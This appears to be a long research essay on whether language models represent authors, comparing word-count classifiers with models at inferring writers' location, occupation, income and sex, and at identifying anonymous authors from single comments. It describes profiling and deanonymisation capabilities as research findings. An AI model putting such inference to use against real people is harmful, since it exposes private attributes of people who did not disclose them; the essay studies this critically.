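The best prediction of the next word depends on how likely each kind of author is, given the text so far, and on what that author would write next. Suppose the text leaves two kinds of author equally likely, and one would write "breakfast" next 60% of the time and the other 10%. The best estimate of the probability of "breakfast" is then 35%. As further words make one author more likely, the prediction moves towards what that author would write.

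*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of personas that can "bind" to whichever one fits the context. It does so because, with enough representative data and ideal training, a model's predictions approach the real distribution of what people write next. On this account, training the model into a chat assistant removes some of that flexibility, because developers want one consistent voice.

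But the equation is true of every correct predictor, however it works internally. An impossibly large table that listed the right probabilities after every possible text would satisfy it without inferring anything about an author. The argument therefore shows that an author model would be useful for prediction, and perhaps that it is the most efficient way to predict well, but it doesn't show that language models have one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes it as a hypothesis that training teaches models to simulate personas, and defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes.

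The more words an attribute of the writer affects, the more training probably pushes a model to represent it. A writer's native language affects nearly every sentence, and their city affects spelling, place names and mentions of the weather. Their exact pay band affects very few words that their job and city don't already explain, so a model could predict text well without representing income separately and infer it only when asked.

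Besides the toy encyclopedia, the clearest evidence Andreas gives for the theory is a 2017 experiment on real text by Radford and colleagues. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without showing it any star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and it classified film reviews the same way with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews accordingly.

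This representation persists and affects what the network writes, which is more than a gender classifier's running score does. But it is about as small as an author model could be, since it captures only one attitude to one product, expressed in almost every sentence of a review.

Andreas also gives an example that uses questions people commonly answer wrongly online. A language model answered about 38% of them truthfully with a standard prompt and 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the share fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so changing the apparent author changed answers that weren't about the author. However, the prompt stated Professor Smith's aims, so the model didn't have to infer them.

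Andreas cautiously describes the findings as "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions that are useful for particular tasks. They make it plausible that language models represent some things about authors, but none involves chained reasoning or an author's city, job or pay.

*Truesight* likewise acknowledges that most of the forum evidence consists of anecdotes and demonstrations. It lists what it calls boring explanations for a correct guess: the text may state the answer, the model may have memorised the author's other writing, or names of places and companies may give the writer away. To rule these out, the post proposes masking names, places and organisations and testing whether the model can still infer the author's attributes from style alone. Masking would remove most of the clues in a chained inference from a ferry and a stadium, so by this standard such inferences are closer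 to the boring explanations than to the ability the test is meant to measure.

### What word counts already explain

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes the sceptics' case best. Researchers often look for author models with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a fact off a language model's internal state. If the probe succeeds, they conclude that the model represents the fact. Garg objects that the internal state depends on the text, so a probe may succeed only because the words give the answer away. The probe's score should therefore be compared with how well a classifier does using only simple features of the text, a baseline Garg calls a floor.

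In 2024, Chen and colleagues published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of Llama-2-Chat, a chat model from Meta. The probes applied after a prompt asking about the user were right 94% to 98% of the time. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations using only words, word pairs and short strings of characters, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time.

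For socioeconomic status, the closest of the four to income, the probe scored 97% and Garg's classifier 96%. Chen and colleagues also applied probes at the end of the user's message, before any such prompt, and these scored slightly lower than Garg's classifier on every attribute.

Much of the reason is that language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and made the attribute obvious. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's way of playing a rich or an elderly user. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy "cannot establish a user model", not that the model lacks one.

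This objection is stronger than the claim that language models are only statistics, because evidence could answer it. Garg applied the same method to probes for whether a statement is true. A classifier trained on the wording of number comparisons scored 49% on Spanish translations, no better than chance. Probes trained on a language model's internal states for the same comparisons scored 97%, so they had detected something other than wording.

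For writers, the equivalent would be a set of texts in which word counts predict city or pay no better than chance but a language model's internal state predicts them well. Chained inferences are useful for building such a set because the texts can be balanced so that each word is equally common under every answer, as in the pairs about Leeds and Perth. A probe that succeeded on these texts would show that the model had combined the clues. Showing that the result was about the author would also require the tests with quotations, fiction and unrelated questions.

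### Rich and superhuman

An author model is rich if it covers many attributes that fit together and change sensibly with the context, and superhuman if it is more accurate than people. These are separate claims, though evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other. Burger and colleagues' gender classifier was more accurate than nearly all the human judges but represented only gender. An old friend may have a very rich model of a writer and still guess badly from one anonymous paragraph.

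Chained inferences tend to look rich but not superhuman. Anyone can follow and check them once told that Melbourne has hook turns, or that winter in July means the southern hemisphere. The cues people miss are mostly small differences in how often writers use common words, which a simple classifier can learn. So a system that clearly beats people at inferring facts about a writer may not need reasoning to do it.

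A good reply to this is that a model can combine ordinary reasoning with far more knowledge than any one reader has. If one reader in ten would recognise each of three local clues, and recognising one made a reader no more likely to recognise the others, only one reader in a thousand would recognise all three. A model trained on much of the internet might recognise all three, along with similar clues for hundreds of other cities, and then infer the city by reasoning that anyone could follow.

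In practice the three clues are far from independent, because a local would recognise them all at once. Whether a model outperforms people therefore depends on which people it is compared with. A model might beat any single reader on comments from two hundred cities and lose to a panel with one resident of each, or to a patient person with a search engine. Broad knowledge of the world can make a model superhuman at inferring attributes without making its representation of the writer any richer.

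A model can sometimes produce a detailed profile just by recognizing the writer. When the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished essay, the model named Piper as the most likely author, according to *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*. Once a model has the name, it can recall the writer's job, employer and years of published opinions without inferring them from clues in the passage. But this works only for people whose writing or biography was in the training data, and it reveals little about how a model represents a writer it doesn't recognize.

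### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, compared expert judgment with mechanical rules and gave a famous example of when a reasoner should beat a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will very probably go to the movies tonight. Somebody who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in its data had one, but a person can see at once why a broken leg matters.

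The ferry comment could also contain a broken leg, a single fact that overrides the other evidence. Suppose it continued, "The agency pays triple until the regular staff end their strike." Everything before that sentence suggests ordinary pay for night work. A word-counting classifier would need labelled texts by strike replacements to learn the exception, and there are probably very few, while a system with general knowledge about strikes and agencies would need none. If reasoning gives language models an advantage over trained classifiers, rare exceptions are a natural place to look for it.

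Meehl's example does not justify trusting experts in general, though. In a 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 136 studies that compared expert judgment with formulas. The experts did better in no more than 5% of them. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl explained part of the reason in a 1989 article in *Science*. When experts are free to overrule a formula, they see too many exceptions, and their mistaken corrections outnumber the good ones. People who know enough to recognise a real broken leg can also think of a plausible reason why almost any case is special.

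Those studies were about human experts, but *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* describes how language models had to deal with an exception. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness by hand, and models had to match the answers to the writers. The youngest had written the most formal and cautious answer. Formal writing usually suggests an older writer, but a teenager writing for a teacher has a reason to be formal, which should weaken the clue.

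Claude Fable 5 matched the teenager's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials. DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42, and mostly attributed the answer to the 28-year-old. A one-sentence reminder that writers may adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points and brought another to a perfect score, but it had no detectable effect on the three weakest. Telling the models that the answers came from a community-college biology final made the most accurate model worse.

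The models that improved could evidently use the idea of a student writing for a teacher, but they hadn't applied it fully until the prompt mentioned it. A good author model would apply it without a reminder, since it would represent a person in a situation and not just a style. Three answers to one question are too few to show how common the failure is. Even the good scores are partly due to the short list of possible writers. When Claude Fable 5 had to estimate the teenager's age without a list, it came within three years, or gave a range that included 17, in only 26% of trials.

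## Word-based classifiers and language models compared on the same attributes

Researchers were locating people from their tweets more than a decade before Staab and colleagues gave Reddit comments to GPT-4. *You Are Where You Tweet* (Cheng, Caverlee and Lee, 2010) used about 4.1 million tweets from 130,689 American users whose profiles named their city. For each word, a program calculated what share of its uses came from each city. "Rockets" was especially common in tweets from around Houston, which has a NASA space center and the Rockets basketball team. To locate a new user, the program added up these shares for every word the user had tweeted and chose the city with the highest total.

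The first version placed only 10% of about 5,000 test users within 100 miles of home, and its average error was 1,773 miles. People use most words everywhere, so most words are weak evidence for the biggest cities. The program also added probabilities instead of their logarithms, so many weak signals could outweigh a few strong ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody in Houston writes 990 ordinary words, each with a share of 8% for New York and 2% for Houston. They also write "rockets" ten times, and that word has a share of 40% for Houston and 5% for New York. The average over all thousand words is about 8.0% for New York and 2.4% for Houston. If the program ignores the ordinary words, the average is 40% for Houston and 5% for New York.

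Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to pick out words used mainly within a small area. They also smoothed the shares, so that estimates for towns with few tweets drew on data from nearby places. With these changes, the program placed 51% of users within 100 miles of home, a generous standard given that New York and Philadelphia are closer together than that. Mahmud and colleagues report that the method identified the exact city less than 5% of the time.

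Only a small number of words were useful for locating users. *@Phillies Tweeting from Philly?* (2012) describes a program that placed about half of its test users within 100 miles of home using no more than 250 local words, which it chose automatically.

### What location classifiers learn

Han, Cook and Baldwin (2014) ranked words by information gain ratio, which is how much a word reduces uncertainty about a user's location, divided by the uncertainty about whether a user has used the word. Pappas, Azab and Mihalcea (2018), in *A Comparative Analysis of Content-based Geolocation in Blogs and Tweets*, compared this with a simpler ranking, based on how much a word's frequency in the state where it is most common exceeds its frequency in the whole country.

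The Twitter collection had 56,750 users, spread equally over the 50 states, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time. A classifier that used every word got 42% right. Han and colleagues' ranking raised this to 53%, and the simpler ranking raised it to 57%. Many of the best words were place names, such as "detroit" for Michigan and "brooklyn" for New York.

Pappas and colleagues also collected as many bloggers as Twitter users. The typical blogger had written more than twice as much text as the typical Twitter user, but the best classifier located only 33% of the bloggers. One likely reason is that tweets contained about one and a half times as many place names per word as blog posts.

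A classifier's accuracy also depends on the kind of text it was trained on. One trained on blogs located 44% of the Twitter users, 13 percentage points fewer than one trained on tweets. A word-counting classifier may therefore do poorly in a comparison with a language model only because its training texts were unsuitable.

Trained on suitable texts, word-based classifiers learn many of the clues that make an inference look well informed. In Rahimi and colleagues' location classifier, the words associated with Chicago include "cta" and "metra", which are transit systems, and "bears", the football team. Those associated with Los Angeles include "lacma", an art museum, "wiltern", a theatre, and "ralphs", a supermarket chain. The classifier's predictions were within 100 miles of home for 55% of users in the largest American collection and 36% in a worldwide collection.

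So a word-counting classifier could learn from labelled text to infer a city from the name of a train line, just as a language model does. The ferry comment is different because it contains no names, only ordinary words such as "ferry", "stadium", "bridge" and "toll". The filters these classifiers relied on would probably discard most of those words.

Mahmud and colleagues had already used an intermediate conclusion in a system that first predicted a user's time zone, state or region and then chose a city within it. The system used a gazetteer, a dictionary of place names, and could use the times when someone tweeted as evidence of their time zone. Among the 100 largest American cities, it identified the exact city for 64% of users. Predicting in two stages was more accurate than predicting the city directly.

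This chained inference uses some world knowledge, but the designers supplied that knowledge and chose the steps. A language model that took similar steps without anyone laying them out would have a more general ability.

### Jobs and pay

Jobs are harder to infer than cities, partly because people mention their work less predictably. For *An analysis of the user occupational class through Twitter content*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Lampos and Aletras (2015) collected nearly 11 million tweets from 5,191 users who gave their job in their profile. They used the profiles to label each user's occupation, but not as input to the classifier.

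The researchers grouped about 71,600 common words into 200 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. One cluster contained "chemotherapy", "diagnosis" and "arthritis", and another contained "undergraduate", "curriculum" and "postgraduate". The input for each user was how many of their words fell into each cluster. The best classifier used these 200 numbers to assign users to one of nine broad job classes, and was right for 52.7% of them. Always guessing the most common class would have been right for 34.4%.

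That classifier was nonlinear, so it could use combinations of topics. A linear classifier, which only adds up a score for each cluster, got 46.9%, so it achieved most of the same improvement over guessing without using combinations.

Later the same year, *Studying User Income through Language, Behaviour and Affect in Social Media* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Volkova and colleagues, 2015) used the same people to study income. The researchers didn't know what any user earned, so they gave each one the average British pay for their group of jobs, taken from an official earnings survey. Every production manager was assigned £50,952 a year and every hairdresser £10,793. The program's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with these figures and were wrong by £9,535 on average.

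The researchers had therefore already inferred pay from job when they made the labels. There were 55 job groups, so a program that identified the group perfectly could get a perfect income score by storing 55 numbers, without any information about the writer's own pay.

The income labels also don't reflect the effect of location on pay. Every nurse in the data has the same income, so a system that correctly estimated a higher income for a nurse in an expensive city would score worse. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues had no reliable locations for their users, so the data may give British salaries to people working in other countries.

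Real incomes are hard to obtain, and other researchers have used similar substitutes. Levy Abitbol, Karsai and Fleury (2019), in *Location, Occupation, and Semantics based Socioeconomic Status Inference on Twitter*, labelled French users in three separate ways:

- For 32,053 users, they estimated a home location from the coordinates attached to tweets and assigned the median income of the surrounding census block, which has about 2,000 residents.
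- For 4,140 users, they took the job title from a LinkedIn profile and looked it up in a salary table.
- For 1,000 homes, they asked architects to judge the residents' status from satellite and street images.

In the census labels, income is inferred from location, and in the LinkedIn labels, it is inferred from occupation. Such indirect labels can be rough. When two architects labeled the same homes, they agreed on whether the status was high or low 82% of the time.

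Aletras and Chamberlain (2018), in *Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language Information*, tested how well job class and income can be predicted without reading tweets. For 4,625 of the users from the two 2015 papers, they used only the accounts each user followed. Their program chose the right job class for 50.4% of users, compared with 49.6% for the word clusters. Its average error on income was £9,048, compared with £9,528 for the best program using the clusters.

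People follow others like themselves, so a nurse's list of accounts probably contains a lot of nurses. A program can use that list to predict occupation without processing any tweets. Accuracy at about this level is therefore no evidence that a system has understood anyone's tweets, let alone reasoned about them.

### The same users, with and without training

*Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested older classifiers and language models on the same task. Two of the researchers worked out the occupations of 383 verified Twitter users from their profiles and tweets, and a third settled disagreements. Each language model then got 50 tweets per user, without the profile, and had to choose an occupation from an official American classification. One version of the task had 18 broad groups and the other had 38 narrower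 ones.

| System | Trained on labelled users? | Correct, 18 groups | Correct, 38 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 78.3% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 71.3% | 57.2% |
| BART | Yes | 70.1% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 67.6% | 56.1% |
| Weighted word counts with gradient boosting | Yes | 55.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | No | 35.8% | 2.6% |
| Word clusters with a Gaussian process | Yes | 22.1% | 13.0% |

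Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. Here its input was word counts, weighted towards rarer words. The bottom row is a new version of the 2015 occupation classifier. BART is a 2019 language model, much smaller than the others in the table except perhaps Llama 3.2.

Most surprisingly, BART outperformed GPT-4o on the 18 groups. Davoudi and colleagues label BART "few-shot" in their results table, which usually means giving a model a handful of examples before it answers. But they explain in their appendix that they fine-tuned BART, adjusting its weights, on a fifth of the labelled data. They gave GPT-4o no labelled examples.

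BART's lead over GPT-4o is also too small to mean much. Davoudi and colleagues seem to have tested the trained systems on only about 77 users, because the scores for BART and gradient boosting match whole numbers of people out of 77, while the language models' scores match whole numbers out of 383. BART was right for 54 of the 77, and GPT-4o's accuracy would correspond to 52. With so few people, the margin of error on BART's score is roughly ten points either way.

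The order reverses when the systems are compared by weighted F1 score, which accounts for how well a system does on each occupation, including how often it wrongly assigns people to it. On the 18 groups, GPT-4o scored 66.0 and BART 63.1. BART's F1 scores were well below its accuracy on both versions of the task, which suggests it did best on common occupations and often missed rare ones.

Gemini's lead over gradient boosting, 22 points on the broad groups and 29 on the narrow ones, is much harder to attribute to chance. But Llama 3.2, also a language model, did worse than word-count classification on both versions, and at least once it answered "Public Service", which wasn't on the list.

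In one printed example of what the task often involved, a user stated outright in tweets that they were a certified emergency manager, and mentioned training courses and response drills. The correct answer was "Other Protective Service Workers", which Gemini chose. GPT-4o chose a group for counselors and social workers, and DeepSeek chose firefighters.

This person states their job in the tweets, so no chain of clues is needed to work it out. The hard part is deciding where an emergency manager belongs in a government classification, which a reader could get wrong even when they know exactly what the person does. The most common confusions between narrow groups were similar, with models mixing up "Entertainers and Performers" and "Media and Communication Workers".

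A model might also have matched some of the users to information about their jobs in its training data. All of the users had verified accounts and more than 500 followers, and the dataset's tweets go up to 2020, well before the language models' training ended. Davoudi and colleagues collected newer tweets to rule out prior exposure in a separate task, deciding whether a given user wrote a tweet, but they didn't do so for occupation.

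### Sex from tweets and income from tables

Staab and colleagues report two comparisons in their appendices, with conflicting results. One uses data from the 2018 PAN competition, in which entrants had to tell whether the author of 100 tweets was a man or a woman. Half the authors were women, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best entry that used only English text was trained on 3,000 labelled authors and got 82.2% right. GPT-4, without any training on the task, got 90.2%.

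These scores were measured on different authors, because Staab and colleagues didn't have the competition's test set and drew 1,900 authors from the training set. The eight-point gap is too large to be chance, but those authors may have been easier to classify. The top three competition entries scored within 1.2 points of each other, which suggests that the methods of the time were close to the limit of what they could learn from those 3,000 authors.

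Inferring a writer's sex rarely requires chained reasoning. Sometimes a reader has to combine two facts, as when a writer mentions compulsory military service in a country that drafts only men. Usually, small habits of style and the occasional mention of a husband or wife are enough. GPT-4's lead on this attribute therefore shows that a language model can beat the best trained classifier by a wide margin on a task where chained inference contributes little.

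In the other comparison, an experiment with New York census records, GPT-4 almost matched a trained classifier at predicting income. Unlike the PAN scores, these results came from the same test cases, 1,000 records held back from training. GPT-4 also came close to the trained classifiers on place of birth and sex, but not on race and education.

The records contain no prose, so GPT-4's result on income must come mostly from knowledge of who earns what, and hardly at all from better language understanding.

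The census task tests only the last step of the ferry inference, since the record already states the job and the area. Davoudi and colleagues' task tests only an earlier step, from tweets to a job. Success at both makes it plausible that a model could infer income from tweets by first inferring the job. But neither comparison tested this, and a model can have both abilities without combining them.

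### What a gap in accuracy can show

Chained reasoning is only one of several possible reasons why a language model outperforms a word-counting classifier. The simplest is that the classifier had too little labelled text to learn from. The 2015 occupation classifier learned from about 4,150 users and was right 52.7% of the time with nine classes. Davoudi and colleagues' version learned from a few hundred users at most and was right 22.1% of the time with 18 groups. The classes and the people differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller training set probably explains much of the drop. Gemini's lead over a classifier trained on so few users is therefore weak evidence of what word counting could do with more data.

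A language model also has knowledge from its initial training, or pretraining, which the census experiment isolates. It represents text better than word counts do, because it takes account of word order and can relate phrases that no labelled user wrote.

BART's results give some idea of how much pretraining and a better representation contribute together. Both BART and gradient boosting learned the task from labelled users, but BART scored 14 points higher with 18 groups and 18 points higher with 38 groups. BART isn't known for multi-step reasoning, so if it can close much of the gap between word counts and Gemini, most of that gap may have nothing to do with chained reasoning. The exact proportions are uncertain because there were so few test users.

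None of these comparisons let the models do much reasoning in writing, either. Davoudi and colleagues told them to return only a category, and Staab and colleagues asked for answers alone in both experiments. Any chained reasoning would have had to happen inside the network. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do if they wrote out their reasoning first. They probably also understate what current models can do, since every model in the comparisons except BART dates from 2023 or 2024.

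Even with better models and much larger samples, average accuracy couldn't separate these explanations. Suppose that 90% of texts contain a clue that gives the answer by lookup, and the other 10% need a chain. A word-counting classifier gets 80% of the lookups right and, by luck, 10% of the chains. Now compare it with two imaginary language models:

| System | Lookups correct | Chains correct | Average |
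|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 80% | 10% | 73% |
| Model that knows more words | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Model that reasons perfectly | 80% | 100% | 82% |

Both models beat the classifier by an average of nine points, so their averages don't show that they do it in different ways. One has learned more local words but cannot chain inferences, while the other's only advantage over the classifier is that it can.

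Averages can still show the most that chaining could contribute. If a tenth of the texts require chained reasoning, it can add at most ten points, so a larger lead must come partly from something else. Chaining could explain all of Gemini's 29-point lead on the narrow occupations only if it was needed for at least 29% of the users. That seems unlikely for people who often tweet about their work, but Davoudi and colleagues didn't record which users' jobs took several steps to infer.

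## Tests on profiles graded by difficulty

In their main experiment, Staab and colleagues recorded how hard each attribute was to infer. They took public Reddit comments posted between 2012 and early 2016, kept those from 381 forums where people were likely to mention personal matters, and randomly selected 520 users. The dataset, PersonalReddit, contains 5,814 comments.

Two of the researchers read the profiles and labelled whichever of eight attributes they could work out for each person. They gave each label a certainty score and a hardness level, both from 1 to 5. After about 112 hours of work they had 1,184 labels, 28% of the 4,160 possible for 520 people. The main test used the 1,066 labels that the labeller was at least "quite certain" about.

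The models received each user's comments without the names of the forums, reasoned in writing, and then gave three guesses for each attribute. GPT-4 did best of the nine models tested in 2023. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2%. Llama-2 matched 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend within the Llama-2 and Qwen3 families, but not across families. Larger models usually both know more and reason better, so this trend would be expected whether they infer attributes by lookup or by chained reasoning.

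GPT-4's accuracy varied a lot by attribute:

| Attribute | Labels | Labels at hardness 3 to 5 | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 53 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 6 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 16 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 93 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 33 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 17 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 9 | 62.5% |

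Most of the labels were easy, so a system that got every label at levels 1 and 2 right and the rest wrong would have scored 78%. Only 14 of the harder labels concern occupation or income, so the experiment provides very little evidence about chains of inference like the one from a ferry to a pay band.

The income score also depends on how the researchers divided incomes into five options. GPT-4 tended to rank "low income" above "no income", and its accuracy rises to about 87% if its second guess counts too.

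### What the hardness levels measure

The labellers followed written guidelines. At level 1 the text states the attribute, and at level 2 the inference is straightforward, as when somebody mentions "my wife". Level 3 takes some additional thought, such as working out the age of a person who finished high school five years ago or recognising a well-known landmark.

For levels 4 and 5, the labellers could use a search engine but not a language model. A typical level 4 clue is the name of a local place to eat ice cream. Level 5 takes considerable effort even with a search engine. In the guidelines' example, a labeller might have to combine a street intersection in Portland with a remark about when marijuana became legal.

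Level 3 includes both short chains and lookups, and level 4 consists largely of lookups of facts the labeller didn't know. The levels reflect how much work an inference was for two particular people. For example, someone from Guelph, Ontario, would recognise the ice cream place in the guidelines at once and might rate the inference 2.

GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3. Staab and colleagues explain that level 4 often requires more searching but less reasoning, which favours a model that has learned many facts. They give exact figures for five of the attributes: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. They also tested GPT-4 on 525 synthetic examples, which they published in place of the real comments.

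| Hardness level | Real labels, five attributes | GPT-4 on real comments | GPT-4 on synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 85.0% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 174 | 78.2% | 75.2% |
| 3 | 95 | 77.9% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 38 | 84.2% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 13 | 69.2% | 64.7% |

The explanation is plausible, and 31 of the 38 level 4 labels are locations, which a single local name can often reveal. But the gap between levels 3 and 4 is only two or three answers, and it disappears on the synthetic examples. The guidelines are better evidence than the scores are for the claim that the hardness levels mix lookup with chained reasoning.

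In the first row, GPT-4 missed 28 of the 187 attributes that the labellers considered explicit. Few of these errors can be failures of chained reasoning, because the information was in the text. Some of GPT-4's answers may have been too vague, since "Ohio" did not count as correct for somebody in Cleveland, and some profiles contain old facts that later comments supersede. If such problems lowered accuracy by 15 points here, a drop of seven more points at level 3 is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 reasons.

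### Counting the steps

The paper illustrates each hardness level with synthetic comments modelled on real ones. Readers can count the steps in an inference from these comments, but not from the hardness levels.

| Comment | Level | Steps | Could a word-counting classifier learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare zones near Stanley Park: lives in Vancouver | 2 or 4 | One | Yes |
| Slang about seats and hawker centres: lives in Singapore | 3 | One per clue, then pooling | Yes |
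| Moon landing at age six, or in first grade: aged 60 | 2 or 3 | Two or three | Yes, given enough examples |
| Compulsory "RS" in Switzerland: male | 4 | Two | Yes, but it would misread some writers |
| Baptism, and ruins partly in the British Museum: lives in Athens | 5 | Three or four | Probably not from single words |
| Teacher paid less than colleagues with a Magister: bachelor's degree | 5 | Three or four | Not the degree, but perhaps the category |

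The Vancouver comment appears in two versions, both of which mention Stanley Park, which is in Vancouver. The level 2 version also says that the writer is in the "western capital of canada", and the level 4 version leaves this out. A reader who knows the park can infer the city in one step from either version, so the two extra levels measure only the work of finding out where the park is. A word-counting classifier would learn to link "stanley" and "park", or the name of the discount ticket, to Vancouver from text by other people there.

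The Singapore comment has at least half a dozen clues, including "kaypoh" (a busybody), "leh" and "hawker center". Malaysians use much of the same slang, but the writer also wishes that "we" were still part of Malaysia, and a reader who knows that Singapore left Malaysia in 1965 can use this to choose between the two countries. This is a small inference, and the answer hardly depends on it, because a classifier could count the word "malaysia" as some evidence for Malaysia and still reach Singapore by adding up the other clues.

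In the level 2 version of the moon landing comment, the writer mentions being six in 1969. In the level 3 version, the writer mentions being in first grade instead, which adds one step and raises the hardness by one level. This is the cleanest comparison in the set. But the writer's current age is a sum, so a program that predicts age from word counts could learn its parts separately. With 2023 as the current year, it could learn 54 years for the moon landing, 6 for first grade and about 18 for starting college. Adding the numbers that apply would then give the right age even for a combination that was not in its training data.

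In the Swiss comment, the writer took school-leaving exams and then had to do "RS" before university. RS is recruit school, the army's basic training, and only men have to do it. A classifier could learn that Swiss people who write "RS" are mostly men, without any information about conscription. It would also label a woman male if she complained about her brother's RS. A version of the comment about a brother could therefore distinguish this classifier from a system that reasons, which the printed comment can't do.

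The Athens comment requires more inference. Ruins that are half in the British Museum are probably those of the Parthenon, which is in Athens, and a baptism with repeated immersion suggests an Orthodox country. Taken individually, the words "british" and "museum" would probably favour London. The writer's mother pushed them around the ruins when they were a baby, which places their childhood in Athens, and the word "here" places them in Greece now. The last step is weak because the label is for current location, and it is a guess that they still live in Athens.

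The teacher's comment is the best example of chained reasoning among the six. The writer started teaching earlier than colleagues who have a Magister, a degree roughly equal to a master's, but a fixed salary table now pays those colleagues more. This implies that the table pays more for a Magister and that the writer doesn't have one. As a teacher, the writer probably has at least a bachelor's. A classifier would associate the word "Magister" with people who have the degree, and so wrongly infer that the writer has one. But PersonalReddit's scheme puts bachelor's and master's degrees in the same category, "college degree", so the classifier's answer would be marked correct without any of this reasoning.

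### Where the right answers came from

The labels are inferences that two people made from the same comments. GPT-4 got no credit for using a clue that both of them missed, and it was marked wrong when its answer was correct but the label was not. The study therefore measures how well a model reproduces what careful readers infer, and it could not have shown an ability beyond theirs.

One partial exception is a set of 51 labels that the labellers could assign only after seeing which forum the comment came from. For example, they didn't recognise a street name until they saw that the forum was about Houston. GPT-4 inferred many of these attributes from the text alone, doing better on them than two people with a search engine had done from the same text, though a panel with one member from each city might have done as well.

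To check the labels, the researchers had a second person label about a quarter of the dataset. Where both labelers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, or 90%. Only seven of the 24 disagreements were serious. The rest were cases like one labeler choosing Boston and the other Massachusetts. On the 222 agreed labels, GPT-4's first guess was right 92.7% of the time. These attributes are probably easier to infer, but the result suggests that some of GPT-4's apparent errors were due to disputable labels. Agreed labels may still be wrong, since both labelers may share an assumption, for example about who posts in a forum on beards.

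Other researchers have judged a model's answers after seeing them, which is weaker evidence. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system in which several copies of a language model collect and interpret a user's posts. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 attributes that the system had inferred about Reddit users. They judged every answer correct at the two highest levels of confidence, which covered 98% of the inferences. Because the users were pseudonymous, this perfect score means only that two readers found the answers reasonable. A check against the users' real cities and jobs would probably have found some errors.

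Writers can supply better answers to test against. Du and colleagues also tested 220 Twitter users whose attributes they could check against public profiles, and *GraphProfiler* (2026) takes labels from flair, the short descriptions that Reddit users attach to their own names. But a model is most likely to recognise people who have public profiles.

### Recognising the writer

Reddit comments from 2012 to 2016 were probably in the training data of many models, so Staab and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised them. They gave a model the beginning of each of the 720 comments that were at least 100 tokens long and compared its continuation with the real last 50 tokens. They read every continuation that closely resembled the original and found, across all the models tested this way, two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a few other passages that are common on the internet.

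This makes it unlikely that the models were reciting the comments. But a model could still recognise the writer, as Claude Opus 4.7 recognised Kelsey Piper. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It named the account behind 69% of the comments without a web search or a list of candidates. The comments postdated its training, so it can't have memorised them word for word.

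Here the right answers came from records of who posted what, so what human readers could infer did not limit the score. But the ability depends on familiarity with the account, since Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the accounts that had no earlier activity in the same forum. A model that recognises an account could already know the author's city and still produce a convincing chain of clues leading to it.

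When Desai and colleagues raised Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on accounts it called a little familiar, but barely changed on accounts it knew very well. They compare this to how thinking helps models recall rare facts. When written reasoning improves accuracy, the improvement may therefore come from better recall, even if the reasoning looks like deduction.

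GPT-4 was probably much worse at recognising people than current models are, and most PersonalReddit users had posted only a handful of comments in the selected forums. Recognition would be a bigger problem if the experiment were repeated with a current model.

### Invented writers

PersonalReddit's creators withheld it to protect the people in it. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with SynthPAI, a dataset of invented people, so that no real person can be recognised.

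GPT-4 first wrote 300 profiles, each specifying the same eight kinds of attributes and a writing style, and the researchers checked them by hand. Language models then played these people in 103 invented discussion threads. Before posting, each model reviewed the discussion and its character's style. Its instructions were to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating the attributes. This produced 7,823 comments, averaging 106 characters each.

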